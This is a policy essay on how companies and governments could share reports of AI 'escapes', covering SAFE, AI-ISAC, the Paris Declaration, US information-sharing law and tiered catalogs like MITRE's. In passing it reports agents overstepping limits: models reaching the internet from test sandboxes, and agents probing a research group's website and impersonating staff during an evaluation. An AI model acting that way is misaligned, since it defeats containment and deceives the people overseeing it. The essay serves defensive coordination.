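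Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects warnings from its members and passes them on. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office were assigned to set it up. In February 2026, a senior CISA official said only that there was an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

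IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres instead. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that outcome, but an existing centre could start sooner. It would still have to recruit the AI developers and testing firms that are the first to see most escapes.

CISA already has its own voluntary process. Its playbook explains how partners can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency, and what the agency will do with that information (CISA, 2025).

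The proposal closest to a catalog of escapes is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and others drafted it for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations. SAFE would collect incidents and near misses in confidence. It could then publish tests, detection rules and safe configurations as "a shared catalog of defensive recommendations", according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

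According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft would give members four business days to send a confidential report, 30 days to publish preliminary facts where appropriate, and 90 days to describe their repairs. The Forum's brief warns that early deadlines produce unreliable reports when they require a finished analysis. SAFE's stages mostly avoid that problem, because the first report needn't explain the cause. The draft also states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." Under that rule, a developer would have to report an escape even if the model had believed its surroundings were simulated.

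Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that near misses would be the most valuable part of the proposed sharing, because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempts to cross a boundary. He is right about that, but internet traffic from a sandbox that should have none is a clear signal, so he goes too far in saying that agent failures have "no signature to match".

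SAFE's main weakness is its membership. Cawley (2026) reports in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that the alliance started without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. SAFE was still a draft open for comments in September, according to the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*.

Governments and companies made a broader promise in Paris on 9 November 2026. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), they commit to early warning and call rapid alert systems essential. They also recognise the value of sharing timely information on "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. That wording fits escapes better than any of the Forum's categories. However, the text sets no date and goes no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports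 that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak.

The Dutch copy of the declaration lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Anadolu Ajansı listed six governments and ten companies in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), and noted that others could still sign. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI appear on both lists, but the Forum's other three members appear on neither.

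| Host | Who can take part | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | six member companies | running; in February 2026 it planned a trial with other AI companies |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | anyone can report; a trusted group receives data | running since October 2024 |
| AI-ISAC | not yet settled | under discussion in February 2026 |
| CISA's playbook | CISA's partners | published in January 2025 |
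| SAFE | members, across the AI industry | draft open for comments in September 2026 |
| Paris Call | governments and companies that sign | commitment made in November 2026, with no alert system yet |

### Legal protection for companies that share

A company that tells others about an escape may hand evidence to a customer who wants to sue or a regulator who wants to investigate. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk for cyber threat information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act lets companies share such information voluntarily with the government and with one another. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* lists the Act's protections, which cover lawsuits, competition law, public-records requests and regulators' use of the information.

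The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap now keeps it in force until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Thirty-five industry groups want Congress to renew it through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that businesses now cite AI as a reason to renew the Act quickly.

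Even after a long renewal, lawyers could disagree about whether the Act covers a company's own agent leaving a sandbox through a setting that the company left open, because Congress wrote the Act with human intruders in mind. If the agent instead exploited a software flaw, a report on that flaw would be easier to defend as cyber threat information.

Other protections have weakened. The Department of Homeland Security recently replaced a council in which companies could discuss threats with officials. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the new council's charter omits the old liability protections. Private contracts such as the Forum's can limit what members do with each other's information, but they can't stop an outsider from suing.

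### Who a closed exchange leaves out

Members of a small group can be more candid, because they know who will read a report and have promised not to misuse it. Attackers also learn less. Suppose each member has a chance *q* of leaking a given secret within a year, independently of the others. With *k* members, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *q* is 2%, a group of six has an 11% chance of a leak and a group of 60 has a 70% chance. The 2% is invented and real leaks would not be independent, but the risk grows quickly with membership.

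The firms left out of the Forum may need its information most. Irregular ran the environments in which models from at least three Forum members reached the internet, yet it isn't a member. Adding it as a seventh member would raise the chance of a leak only from 11% to 13%. Smaller testing firms are left out too. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff during an evaluation that involved the firm Trajectory Labs. The agents reached no private data.

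Small developers and companies that run open models are outside the Forum too. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that covers them. They note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Academics also lack access, so fewer people can check whether the members' fixes work. The Forum's planned trial with other frontier AI companies would help some developers but not reach testing firms or academics.

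### Public signals and restricted details

A catalog doesn't have to choose between a public list and a closed group, because it can give different readers different parts of the same entry:

| Who can read it | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Anyone | class of escape, what started it, signals in the logs, response and fix; the product's name once its maker has fixed the flaw |
| Developers, operators, testing firms and researchers whom the host has vetted | working tests, names of products with unfixed flaws, and transcripts with private data removed |
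| The host's own staff | the reporting organisation's identity and its original logs |

Each restricted detail should have a date by which the host either publishes it or gives a reason for withholding it. Otherwise editors will tend to leave everything restricted, since nobody blames them for withholding details. The working tests may need to stay private for longer, like any held-out test set.

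MITRE comes closest to running this kind of tiered arrangement now. Anyone can read ATLAS, the trusted group gets anonymised incident data, and MITRE receives the original reports. Tying membership to reporting incidents gives companies a reason to contribute, but a university team with no incident to report would need another way to join. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly keeps some of its escape tests public and others private.

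Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June, shares information about flaws in open-source software in stages. It has a shared response team and one standard process for coordinated disclosure, and its founding participants include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has only part of a tiered system, because it plans to share tools that are too sensitive to publish, but its public documents contain no signals that an operator could search for.

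MITRE could probably add escapes to its catalog soonest, because its reporting form is already open and covers accidents. It would need reports from the large developers, but Microsoft was the only Forum member among the companies it named as collaborators in 2024. An agreement with the Forum might be a quicker way to get those reports than building a new exchange.
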